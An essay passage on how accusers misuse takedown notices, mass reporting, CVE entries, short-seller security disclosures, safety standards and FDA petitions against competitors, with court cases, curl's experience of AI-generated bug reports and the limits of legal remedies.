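Section 512(f) allows the target of a false notice to sue anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that something infringes copyright, and to recover losses, costs and legal fees. But the misrepresentation must be knowing, and in *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an accuser who makes an honest mistake is not liable, even if the mistake was unreasonable.

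The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015). Stephanie Lenz had posted a 29-second home video of her children dancing to a Prince song. An assistant at Universal, which managed Prince's copyrights, included it in a list of more than 200 videos for YouTube to remove. Lenz's first counter-notice failed because it lacked the required words about perjury. She found a lawyer who worked for free, sent a second counter-notice and got the video back about six weeks after its removal.

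The court decided that an accuser must consider fair use, the rule that permits some copying without a licence, before sending a notice. But an accuser that does so and sincerely reaches the wrong answer is not liable. The accused can also win by proving wilful blindness, meaning that the accuser thought the use was very probably lawful and deliberately avoided finding out. Lenz could not show that Universal had thought this. One judge dissented in part, arguing that if a company claims a belief without having checked, it knows it has no basis for the claim. His test would be much easier to apply to a competitor that sends notices without looking into them.

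Lenz v. Universal matters to competitors because it determines what the accused has to prove. Lenz and Universal were never competitors themselves, and nothing suggests that Universal wanted to harm her. They settled.

A good argument for the strict standard is that a lower one could deter "legitimate takedown or put-back requests", as the US Copyright Office warned in 2020, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Copyright Office Says Courts Have Construed DMCA Too Favorably for Online Providers* (2020). A photographer who finds her work on a stranger's website can't be sure how a court would rule on fair use. If an unreasonable mistake could cost her thousands of dollars, she might not complain, just as the doctor who sees a real fault in an AI model might not report it for fear of a fine.

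People with a good case can fail at the first stage of a lawsuit because they must make a plausible claim about what the accuser believed, without access to the accuser's emails that might prove it. *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* (Goldman, 2026) reports that claims under section 512(f) still rarely survive that stage.

A dispute between two washing-machine sellers shows many other ways to lose such a lawsuit. GoPlus and Ningbo Yituo bought from the same factory, which used one mould for both, so their machines looked identical. GoPlus had registered a copyright in a drawing of the design and sent Amazon copyright notices against Ningbo Yituo's listings. Ningbo Yituo sued, arguing that GoPlus had not drawn the design and that the registration did not cover actual machines.

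*Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the court rejected the claim in October 2025. The court held that section 512(f) covers false statements about infringement but not false statements about who owns the copyright. It also decided that the copyright in a drawing could extend to a machine, and that GoPlus had not acted in bad faith. Ningbo Yituo had also brought a state-law claim for interference with its business. Federal copyright law blocks such claims, and the court ordered Ningbo Yituo to pay $27,000 in legal fees for bringing it.

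This was a dispute between direct competitors, and the notices presumably removed competition for GoPlus. But the court did not find the notices false, and GoPlus had a document transferring the factory's copyright to it. An impostor who owns no copyright would benefit from the same ruling on ownership.

Alper Automotive is one of the few companies to take such a case against a competitor to trial and win. Its accuser, Day to Day Imports, had an exclusive licence to sell a similar dashboard sticker on Amazon and believed that the licence covered Alper's simpler version. Alper's lawyer explained several times why this was wrong. The court found that Day to Day's August notice was at least negligent and that its notice of 1 November 2018 was reckless. Neither is enough for liability. By 19 November, however, Amazon had restored the listing three times and Day to Day had never asked why. The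 court held that Day to Day was by then wilfully blind and was using notices to suppress a competitor.

Alper received $396.95 because the court counted only the five days of lost sales after the last notice, plus three hours of work at $15 an hour. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2022, and the trial court later awarded $273,000 in legal fees and $10,000 in costs, according to *11th Circuit UPHOLDS a 512(f) Plaintiff Win on Appeal* (Goldman, 2022). Day to Day therefore faced a bill of about $283,000 over a few hundred dollars of harm, so *F* can be large in the inequality for when a lie is profitable. But *d*, the chance of facing that bill, is tiny, since few companies would spend four years in court to recover $400. Day to Day had also agreed before the trial that wilful blindness would be enough for Alper to win, a concession that future accusers are unlikely to make.

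Most other successful claims have little to do with competition. *WordPress parent company wins suit fighting false DMCA copyright claims* (Retraction Watch, 2015) reports that a court awarded $25,084 against the press officer of Straight Pride UK, a group that had tried to silence a critic by using a copyright notice to remove a blog post about it. That award came by default, as did the California Beach Company's $317,000, which Goldman doubts the company will ever collect.

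People accused of copying can lie too. Moonbug accused BabyBus, a rival maker of children's videos, of copying its work. Goldman's *Another 512(f) Claim Fails* reports that a jury found BabyBus's counter-notice to be a knowing misrepresentation and awarded $10,000 for it, on top of more than $17 million for the infringement. If the law had required sites to restore material as soon as the accused objected, BabyBus could have used that rule to keep selling copied work. The 10-day wait that hurts an honest lamp seller exists partly to prevent this.

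### When the number of reports counts as evidence

A user who reports a post on a social network usually makes no sworn statement and claims no ownership of the content. A single report is weak evidence, so a platform may rely on how many it gets. This is sensible if users decide independently whether to report. Suppose one video in 100 breaks the rules, and each user is ten times as likely to report a video that breaks them as one that doesn't. One report raises the chance that the video breaks the rules from 1% to about 9%. A second raises it to 50% and a third to 91%, so a platform that automatically hides a video after three reports would usually be right.

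If one person controls all three accounts, the three reports contain no more information than one, so the chance is still about 9% at best. But the platform would hide the video anyway. In mass reporting, one person uses many accounts like this, or a group coordinates many reports, to make a complaint look widely shared.

Raising the threshold from three reports to thirty helps less than it might seem, because someone with a hundred accounts can still reach it. It also keeps the reports that matter from taking effect, such as those from five customers who have burned their hands on a faulty kettle.

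Human review makes the number of reports less important. YouTube says that human reviewers assess flagged videos against its rules, and that a creator whose video is removed can usually appeal. Repeated reports can still help an attacker if each one leads to a new review. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 1% of harmless videos and decide independently. The chance of getting a harmless video removed is then 1% with one report and 63% with 100. The platform can prevent this by combining reports about the same video and reviewing it once.

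The best-known mass-reporting networks have had political aims. In December 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against critics of the government. Some members set up fake accounts in a critic's name and then reported the critic's real account as the fake. This was harassment with no sign of commercial competition, but a company could use the same method against a competitor.

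It would not need to recruit anyone, either. In August 2021 the news site Motherboard reported that people were offering to get Instagram accounts banned for about $60. For a shop that depends on Instagram for its customers, the cost of an attack, *c* in the inequality, could therefore be less than an hour's sales. The sellers of these bans have no reason to ask whether a customer is a business rival, so the price doesn't indicate how many competitors buy them.

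On a shopping site, a false safety complaint can work the same way. Suppose a company uses five accounts to buy five of a competitor's phone chargers at $20 each, then reports that all five overheated. The marketplace sees five verified customers reporting the same fire risk. It can't examine the chargers immediately, and it would bear some of the blame for a fire, so it suspends the listing. A rule that only buyers may complain protects sellers less here than Expedia's rule protected hotels, because a charger costs less than a night in a room.

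The accused seller also has less protection than in a copyright dispute. The DMCA's deadlines do not apply to safety complaints, so the listing stays down until the marketplace decides, although sellers in the European Union can appeal to independent bodies. A seller cannot easily prove that chargers did not overheat if customers never returned them. The marketplace could ask the complainants to send the chargers in. This would help expose an invented fault and would give five real customers a simple way to support their claim.

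Competitors do attack one another on these sites by other means. In September 2020, US prosecutors charged six people with a scheme to bribe Amazon staff, and several of them later pleaded guilty. According to the indictment, the bribes paid for attacks on rival sellers' accounts and listings, and for the return of products that Amazon had suspended, including some that customers had reported as unsafe and household electronics that Amazon considered a fire risk.

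## Security disclosures used against vendors

A false report about software is easier to expose than one about an overheated charger, because anyone with the same version of the program can repeat the test. Security researchers also have established procedures for making and contesting accusations. Even so, some accusers have stood to profit from exaggerated reports, and many other people have submitted incorrect ones without meaning harm.

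Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs inside phones, cars and televisions. His *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's security team handles coordinated disclosure. A researcher submits a private report, and someone on the seven-person team usually replies within an hour. The team tests the claim, which takes between hours and several days, and dismisses most reports. If the flaw is real, the team and the researcher agree on its severity and work out a fix.

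Researchers normally give a company at least 90 days' notice before publishing a security flaw, according to Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018). This is only a custom, and even the CVE Program, which runs the main public catalogue of software flaws, does not require any particular disclosure policy.

### CVE numbers and severity scores

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a catalogue that gives each publicly known security flaw a number, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. More than 500 organisations can issue these numbers, including many software companies that issue them for their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an organisation should have reasonable evidence that someone could exploit the flaw to do harm. If it still can't decide after a good-faith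 effort, it should issue a number anyway, which risks false entries in order to avoid missing ones. According to *Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database* (2026), the organisations check that a report is formally consistent and try to issue numbers quickly. A CVE number therefore doesn't prove that anyone has reproduced the flaw.

Nor does it indicate how dangerous the flaw is. For that, analysts often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a severity score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the score for a flaw that affects only the program containing it is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. One part measures the damage:

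6.42 × [1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)(1 − *z*)]

Here *x*, *y* and *z* are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each set to 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The other part measures how easy the attack is. It is 8.22 multiplied by four factors, which are smaller if the attacker must already have access to the machine, overcome special obstacles, have an account or get a user to do something.

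An entry about curl shows how wrong such a score can be. Users can tell curl how many seconds to wait before it retries a failed transfer. The program converted that number to milliseconds, and an extremely large value could overflow the space reserved for the result, leaving a much smaller number. curl might then retry within seconds instead of waiting hundreds of millions of years. A user reported this in July 2019. Stenberg told him it was a bug but not a security problem, and the project released a fix that September.

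Four years later, somebody obtained a CVE number for the same bug, CVE-2020-19909, without telling the curl team. Stenberg complained in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023) that the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had scored it 9.8. He reported in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023) that NVD told him the entry had contained very little information and that its policy in such cases was to assume the worst. NVD had assumed that anyone on the internet could use the bug to cause a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. That made the damage part of the score 5.87 and the ease part 3.89 (8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85), for a total of 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

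After Stenberg objected, NVD assumed instead that an attacker would need an account on the machine and could cause only a low loss of availability. The damage part fell to 1.41 and the ease part to 1.83, which gave a score of 3.3. Stenberg still denied that the bug was a security problem, since nobody would trigger it except on purpose.

Many other websites had also repeated the 9.8 score. Nobody knows who requested the score, and nothing suggests that a competitor did. But when a scoring policy assumes the worst about missing details, a dishonest accuser could leave them out to raise the score, and the accused would then have to supply them.

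### Disputed and rejected entries

Stenberg also asked MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, to reject the entry. MITRE refused, arguing that the overflow was a real weakness that could make curl flood a network with retries.

An organisation can withdraw a CVE entry by rejecting it, for instance because the flaw does not exist or already has another number. An entry tagged "disputed" stays in the catalogue with a note that explains the disagreement. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE programme's podcast, We Speak CVE.

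If a researcher gets a CVE number for a software flaw that the vendor believes does not exist, the vendor can dispute the entry under the CVE Program's dispute policy (2022) by sending evidence to the organisation responsible for it. That organisation has three business days to acknowledge the dispute and five more to decide, though it can take longer if it tells the parties. The vendor can appeal to a supervising organisation, called a Root, then to a top-level Root, and then to a Council of Roots, which may decline the case. If the vendor's objection is valid but the responsible organisation won't change the entry, another designated organisation adds a "disputed" tag after the appeals end. The policy does not provide for suspending the entry during the dispute.

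Few CVE entries are disputed. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE board, counted them in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). Of about 40,000 entries for 2025, 120 carried the "disputed" tag in early January 2026. Another 18 had carried it before they were rejected, so about one in eight disputes ended with the entry's removal. The share for 2024 was much higher, at 82 out of 187, or 44%.

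Beardsley suggests that disputes may be rare because most entries are mostly sound, or because the dispute process is too much trouble. Some evidence supports the second explanation. SecurityBrief reports that software maintainers often fix the reported bug instead of contesting the entry. Plugin Vulnerabilities (2023) tried to dispute an entry that lacked the details needed to check it, and concluded that the process was broken.

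### Vendors that deny real flaws

A vendor can also use the CVE rules to resist reports of real flaws. A company that issues CVE numbers has the right of first refusal over flaws in its own products, so a researcher must ask the company to confirm the flaw. If the company denies that an unpublished flaw exists, the researcher must go through the dispute procedure. If the flaw is already public, the company has 72 hours to act before a Root decides. The company can also reject a published entry that it controls if it explains why. A busy customer may treat a "disputed" tag on an entry as a reason to delay installing a fix.

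One reader told Stenberg that if only maintainers could file entries, vendors would hide many flaws. Another asked who would warn the public about software whose developers had abandoned it or died. Both are good reasons to let outsiders file, even though an outsider filed the bad curl entry.

*Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) found 172 security advisories from which maintainers had omitted a CVE number without a valid reason. Without the number, projects that used the affected software got no automatic alert. The omissions look more like neglect than concealment, because the maintainers had published the advisories. The evidence for many of the flaws was also weak, since 159 of the advisories had no working demonstration.

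The CVE procedure can overrule a vendor. In one case described in CVE Board minutes, another organisation acted for a researcher in disputing a vendor's handling of a report, and eventually published the entry itself. Few entries are tagged "disputed", so vendors can't be using the tag to dismiss many flaws. But those counts leave out flaws that never received a CVE number, so they don't measure how often vendors persuade researchers not to file.

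Bad reports make this problem worse, because a maintainer angered by them may well dismiss a true one. According to JFrog's *Vulnerability or not a Vulnerability* (2026), years of bad reports have left maintainers "primed to respond with anger rather than explanation".

### MedSec, Muddy Waters and St. Jude Medical

The security company MedSec found flaws in the devices of St. Jude Medical, a maker of pacemakers and defibrillators. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling, instead of warning St. Jude. MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, explained the decision by saying that St. Jude "would sweep this under the rug", SecurityWeek reported.

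A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. If it sells 100,000 shares at $80 and the price falls to $72, it makes $800,000 before costs. MedSec's payment would also grow as St. Jude's share price fell, according to HIPAA Journal's *St. Jude’s Medical Accused of Failing to Address ‘Stunning’ Cybersecurity Flaws*. Neither company competed with St. Jude, but both stood to gain if its share price fell. They only had to persuade investors, who can sell without waiting for a regulator to investigate. St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% on 25 August 2016, the day they published their report, as Pressman (2016) reported in *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*.

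The report contained few technical details, which may have protected patients from attackers but also made its claims hard to check. Researchers at the University of Michigan examined a screenshot of error messages that the report presented as proof of a security breach. They found that a device produces the same messages when the wires that connect it to the heart are not plugged in, according to Medical Xpress (2016). This discredited the screenshot as proof of a breach, but it did not show that the devices were secure.

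St. Jude disputed the report the day after it came out. Muddy Waters replied in *St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)* with a video of what it called a crash attack on a pacemaker, and with an analysis by a former CIA polygrapher who claimed to find signs of deception throughout St. Jude's statement. The polygrapher's analysis, even if accurate, could not show whether an attacker could crash a pacemaker. St. Jude then said that the video showed a security feature that locks out radio communication, MPO reported, and the following month it sued both companies for defamation.

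In October 2016, experts working for the defendants backed MedSec's claims, according to a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News. The cryptographer Matthew Green recalled in Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that he was on a team that went to Miami and validated some of the flaws. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the government's industrial cybersecurity team later confirmed vulnerabilities in the Merlin@home transmitter, which communicates with the implants. Their findings are stronger evidence, because one side in a lawsuit had hired the earlier experts. RAPS noted at the time that the recall or halt in sales predicted by Muddy Waters had not happened. The FDA did later recall many of the devices, according to Green.

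MedSec was right about important flaws, even though the report supported its case with a misleading screenshot. MedSec went to an investor because it had a financial interest, but that interest is not evidence of whether the transmitter was secure.

Later coverage also exaggerated the danger. One article reported a government finding that St. Jude had neglected its security and quality rules and that this had led to at least one death. A reader of Schneier on Security (2017) pointed out that the death involved a defective battery, not a security flaw.

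### CTS Labs and AMD

In March 2018 CTS Labs, a little-known company in Tel Aviv, announced four classes of flaws in AMD processors after giving AMD 24 hours' notice. In a disclaimer in its report, the company said it "may" have an economic interest in the share prices of the companies it wrote about, which does not establish whether it had bet against AMD.

Viceroy Research, a financial firm that had previously promoted short selling, obtained the findings before publication, according to SearchSecurity. It declared that AMD was worth "$0.00" and would have to file for bankruptcy. CTS's finance chief had been a managing director at an investment firm. Jake Williams, the president of another security company, told CyberScoop that giving AMD such short notice "suggests an underlying motive".

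CTS told Tom's Hardware that it had decided not to wait because AMD would need many months, or even a year, to fix the problems. A company choosing processors that month would have wanted to know about the problems. But even if the fixes would take that long, CTS could have given AMD a week or two to check the findings and prepare advice for its customers.

CTS had the security firm Trail of Bits review its technical report and the code that demonstrated the attacks, and Trail of Bits confirmed the flaws. SecurityWeek reported that other independent researchers later confirmed them too, although many professionals thought CTS had greatly exaggerated their severity. An attacker could use the flaws only after gaining elevated privileges on the machine, according to SecurityWeek, and someone with that much control can already do a lot of damage. The flaws could still make an attack worse by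 letting malicious code run inside the chipset's own processor.

Trail of Bits confirmed that the flaws existed, but this did not support Viceroy's claim that AMD was worthless, and AMD did not go bankrupt. If a competitor publishes an independently confirmed flaw, the recipient still has to find out what an attacker needs to exploit it and how much harm would follow. In this case, the need for elevated privileges mattered more to most customers than the number of flaws.

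### The allegation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees of the Moscow security company Kaspersky Lab had accused it of spending years tricking rivals' antivirus programs into treating harmless files as malicious (Menn, 2015, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*). The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast.

Antivirus companies share samples of malicious files so that each can learn from the others' discoveries. According to *Report claims Kaspersky faked malware to trip up competitors’ products*, former employees said that Kaspersky had staff study how a rival's program recognised malware, then build a bad file with the same identifying features as a common harmless one. A rival that blacklisted the bad file would then block the harmless one too, and some programs deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers.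 Customers would blame the antivirus program, with no reason to suspect anyone else.

The former employees also said that Kaspersky's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller companies that he thought were copying his software. This account appears in *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, iTnews' republication of the Reuters story.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running a secret campaign to trick competitors, calling the accusations "meritless and simply false" and its accusers anonymous and disgruntled. Eugene Kaspersky said his firm had been a victim of such attacks. The head of Kaspersky Lab's main Russian competitor, Dr.Web, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose rivals who blindly accepted other firms' malware reports.

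ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* reported that AVG and Microsoft had noticed a campaign to cause false positives before the Reuters story, so somebody probably did plant such files. Neither company named a culprit, and nobody publicly established who made the files, whether Eugene Kaspersky ordered any of them or how much business his rivals lost. Dr.Web's account does not settle the matter either, since a company could use similar files to expose copying or to sabotage a rival. An honest experimenter would choose a file that no customer needs and publish the result. The two former employees' account could be true even if they held a grudge.

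### Reports written by AI

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid rewards for security reports. The program uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000. In a series of posts that includes *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that for years more than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025. He blamed reports made up by AI and people who exaggerated whatever they found into a critical flaw.

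Stenberg first added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. According to LWN, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026 he stopped paying rewards, which removed the main reason to invent a flaw, and the number of reports dropped substantially. He had also moved reporting to a different website at the same time, so he could not tell how much of the drop came from ending the rewards.

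The reports then got better. By April, about 16% described real vulnerabilities, according to Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) in *Copilot or Culprit?*. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every report of the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. The problem was now volume. During one bad week that month, curl received about ten new reports a day, he wrote in his weekly email of 24 October 2026.

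In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products after a surge of invalid AI-generated reports, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google had already warned in March about reports of hallucinated bugs, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*.

Liu and colleagues examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The share involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers could count AI use only if the reporter mentioned it or a maintainer suspected it. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers had ruled on, the valid share grew by almost five percentage points per quarter. But maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers (code or instructions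 meant to demonstrate a bug), compared with 5.14% of other reproducers.

Exaggerated vulnerability reports have persisted after fabricated ones declined. In November 2026 a scanning service run by Anthropic emailed curl a list of 45 "security vulnerabilities". Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five of them, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all, and found one so wrong that the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought the service was much too quick to call a bug a vulnerability. His team had recently raised its standard for confirming vulnerabilities, so it might have confirmed a few more of the 45 a year earlier.

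The curl project had asked for the scan, and Anthropic sent the results privately to people who could check them, so there was no malice in the disclosure. A competitor that published the same list under the headline "45 security vulnerabilities" would have misled customers badly, even though 41 of the 45 reports described real defects.

Stenberg can't just ignore minor reports. He explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that if curl refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, the reporter can appeal and another organisation will issue one. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders can help check them. The team still handles serious flaws privately, because attackers can read public reports too. Some people worried that a researcher might underrate a serious flaw and post it publicly. Stenberg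 thought the risk was low, because researchers almost never understate what they have found.

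## Competitors' use of safety standards, product warnings and complaints to regulators

People who buy boilers, wiring or medicine usually can't test a safety accusation themselves, as the curl team can by checking its own code. They rely on a standards body or a regulator to judge what is safe, much as computer users rely on a security program. If a company persuades either one to accept its accusation against a competitor, the company no longer needs customers to trust its word.

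### The boiler letter

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes safety codes, and by 1982 its boiler code applied in 46 US states. A heating boiler that runs low on water can explode, so the code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of a glass gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a newcomer, Hydrolevel, introduced one with a time delay. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important customer of McDonnell & Miller, switched to Hydrolevel.

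The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes how McDonnell & Miller responded. John James, one of its vice presidents, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped write a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, worded to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller vice president put his name to it. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who could reply without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the reply as unofficial.

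Hardin therefore answered a question he had helped write. He wrote that a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery.

The reply was misleading because a delay does no harm if the device sits high enough. If the water falls two centimetres a minute and the device waits 30 seconds, mounting it one centimetre higher makes up for the delay. McDonnell & Miller nevertheless instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code. Customers might have dismissed that claim from a competitor, but would take it much more seriously from the engineers who wrote the code.

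Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not forbid time delays. But it also "confirmed the intent" of the original letter and added a warning about delays at the suggestion of James, who by then chaired the subcommittee, and customers stayed wary. After a newspaper reported on the affair in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that its officials had all behaved properly. It never discovered James's part in the letter, which became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel then sued under antitrust law, and before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

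The other defendants settled, leaving only ASME, which argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three. Five of the six justices relied on a rule called apparent authority, which makes an organisation responsible for what its representative does if outsiders reasonably believe he is acting for it. Customers believed the letter because it came from ASME, and only ASME could set up procedures to stop its officials from misusing its name. The majority also reasoned that if ASME were liable only for schemes it had approved, it could protect itself by making sure it never found out about them.

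The dissenting justices pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one dishonest answer had exposed a non-profit society to triple damages. Standards bodies that fear such damages might stop answering questions, including questions about real dangers. But a rule that nobody may answer an inquiry he helped to write would have stopped Hardin and been almost no burden on ASME. The majority noted that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation "reasonably supported by health or safety considerations", so the decision does not make a standards body liable whenever it honestly calls a product unsafe.

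### A packed vote on plastic conduit

Steel producers had to win a vote at the National Fire Protection Association's annual meeting to keep a competing product out of the National Electrical Code. The association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes the code, and many state and local governments copy it into law. In 1980 the code permitted steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building, and a company called Indian Head asked the association to approve plastic conduit as well. One of the association's expert panels agreed, so the proposal needed only a simple majority at the meeting.

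According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal to approve plastic conduit. Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them.

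However, there were scientific grounds for fearing that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in high-rise fires, and a jury found that Allied Tube acted at least partly on a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. These approvals weaken the case for a complete ban in 1981 but don't show that the concern about tall buildings was dishonest.

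The jury still found Allied Tube liable, because the company had subverted the association's procedure and harmed competition. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million. Allied Tube could have presented its evidence about fumes to the association and argued forcefully, but it could not fill the room with voters who shared its financial interest.

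Two justices dissented, worried that anyone who helped write a safety code could now face an antitrust suit over the code's effects on competition. The majority replied that its ruling covered only a company that has an economic interest in the decision and helps make it, not one that only tries to persuade others. This distinction helps honest accusers, since an engineer from a steel company who describes a real fire risk to an independent panel is only trying to persuade it.

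### The right to complain to the government

Allied Tube would probably have been safe from antitrust law if it had lobbied state legislatures directly. Its main defence was the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court decisions of 1961 and 1965, which protects people who ask the government to act, even if the action would hurt their competitors. In the 1961 case, railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws against heavy trucks, claiming that truckers damaged roads and broke the law. The Court held that antitrust law did not apply, even though the railroads used deceptive methods and wanted to destroy the truckers' business. In 1972 it extended similar protection to people who petition government agencies and courts.

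Allied Tube argued that it deserved the same protection because governments routinely adopted the electrical code. The Court disagreed, because the association was a private body and many of its members had money at stake. It added that Allied Tube remained free to lobby governments directly. The same freedom covers a drug company that reports a competitor to a regulator, or an AI company that lobbies for a safety rule its competitors would struggle to meet.

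The doctrine has an exception for a "sham", in which a company uses a government procedure as a weapon without really caring about the result. The U.S. Supreme Court set the modern test for sham lawsuits in *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993). Film studios had sued a Palm Springs resort for renting videodiscs to guests to watch in their rooms. The studios competed with the resort because they licensed their films to hotels through a cable service. They lost, and the resort claimed that the lawsuit had been a sham.

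A court must first decide whether the lawsuit was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable person could realistically have expected to win. If so, and only then, it may ask whether the company was trying to hurt a competitor through the legal process itself. The studios had a reasonable basis to sue because courts elsewhere had ruled for copyright owners in similar cases. Their motives were therefore irrelevant, and the resort had no right to search their files for evidence of them.

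Suppose company A asks a regulator to suspend company B's medical AI model, and the complaint has a reasonable chance of success. If courts applied the same test, A would be protected even if its emails showed that it cared only about delaying B. If a bad motive were enough to remove that protection, B could sue even over a true complaint, and A might spend years handing over emails and defending its motives. Some competitors would keep quiet about real dangers as a result.

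The First Amendment to the US Constitution also guarantees the right to petition the government, and *Noerr-Pennington Safeguarding the First Amendment* (2014) defends a narrow sham exception on that ground. Justice John Paul Stevens made a similar point in the videodisc case, writing that "access to the courts is far too precious a right" to infer wrongdoing merely because someone sought a competitive advantage in a doubtful case.

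*Making Sense of Antitrust Petitioning Immunity* (Elhauge, 1992) criticised the Court's earlier practice of deciding each case on its own facts, which had produced inconsistent rulings, long uncertainty and ever more litigation. The paper, written before the Court adopted its two-step test, also observed that *Allied Tube* and two later decisions had already drastically narrowed the sham exception.

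The test can catch a baseless accusation but is poorly suited to a selective one. A complaint built on four genuine bad answers out of 1,000 may look strong to a reasonable person who does not know about the other 996. Stevens also warned that a company might have a realistic chance of winning something, but so little that suing would still be unreasonable. Spending $1 million on a lawsuit to recover $500 would be an example. The Court also left open how far lies to a court or agency remove the protection, though it had suggested in 1972 that false statements are less tolerable there than in politics.

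### Safety petitions against generic drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets anyone file a "citizen petition" asking it to take or refuse an action. The maker of a brand-name drug can use one to ask the FDA to require further tests before approving a generic, a cheaper copy of the drug. The concern may be genuine, since a copy of an inhaled drug, for example, might contain the right ingredient but deliver too little of it to the lungs. The brand-name company knows its drug well enough to spot such a problem, but it stands to lose most of its sales once the generic is available.

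The FDA rejects most of these petitions. Michael Carrier and Daryl Wander's *Citizen Petitions: An Empirical Study* (2012) found that the agency denied 81% of the petitions that brand-name companies filed against generics from 2001 to 2010. *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (2016), by Carrier and Carl Minniti, found a 92% denial rate for petitions from 2011 to 2015 that could affect a pending application for a generic or similar drug. Brand-name companies filed most of these petitions, and 39% arrived within six months of when a patent or other legal protection for the drug expired.

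Neither figure measures how often accusations were false. The FDA may deny a petition because its scientists have already dealt with the concern, or because they weigh uncertain evidence differently. It has also denied some petitions without commenting on their merits because it had to reply before it had finished reviewing the generic. Late filing is suspicious, but a company may have little reason to study a competing product until it is about to appear. The FDA granted some petitions, about one in twelve in the later study, and some of these asked for something worth doing.

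In 2007, Congress added section 505(q) to the federal drug law to try to stop petitions from delaying generic drugs. The FDA may delay a generic because of a petition only if it decides the delay is necessary to protect public health. The agency originally had 180 days to answer a petition, and Congress cut this to 150 in 2012. Petitioners must certify that they have included the unfavourable information they know of, and must disclose who is paying them and when they learned of the facts they rely on. The FDA can also reject a petition at once if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

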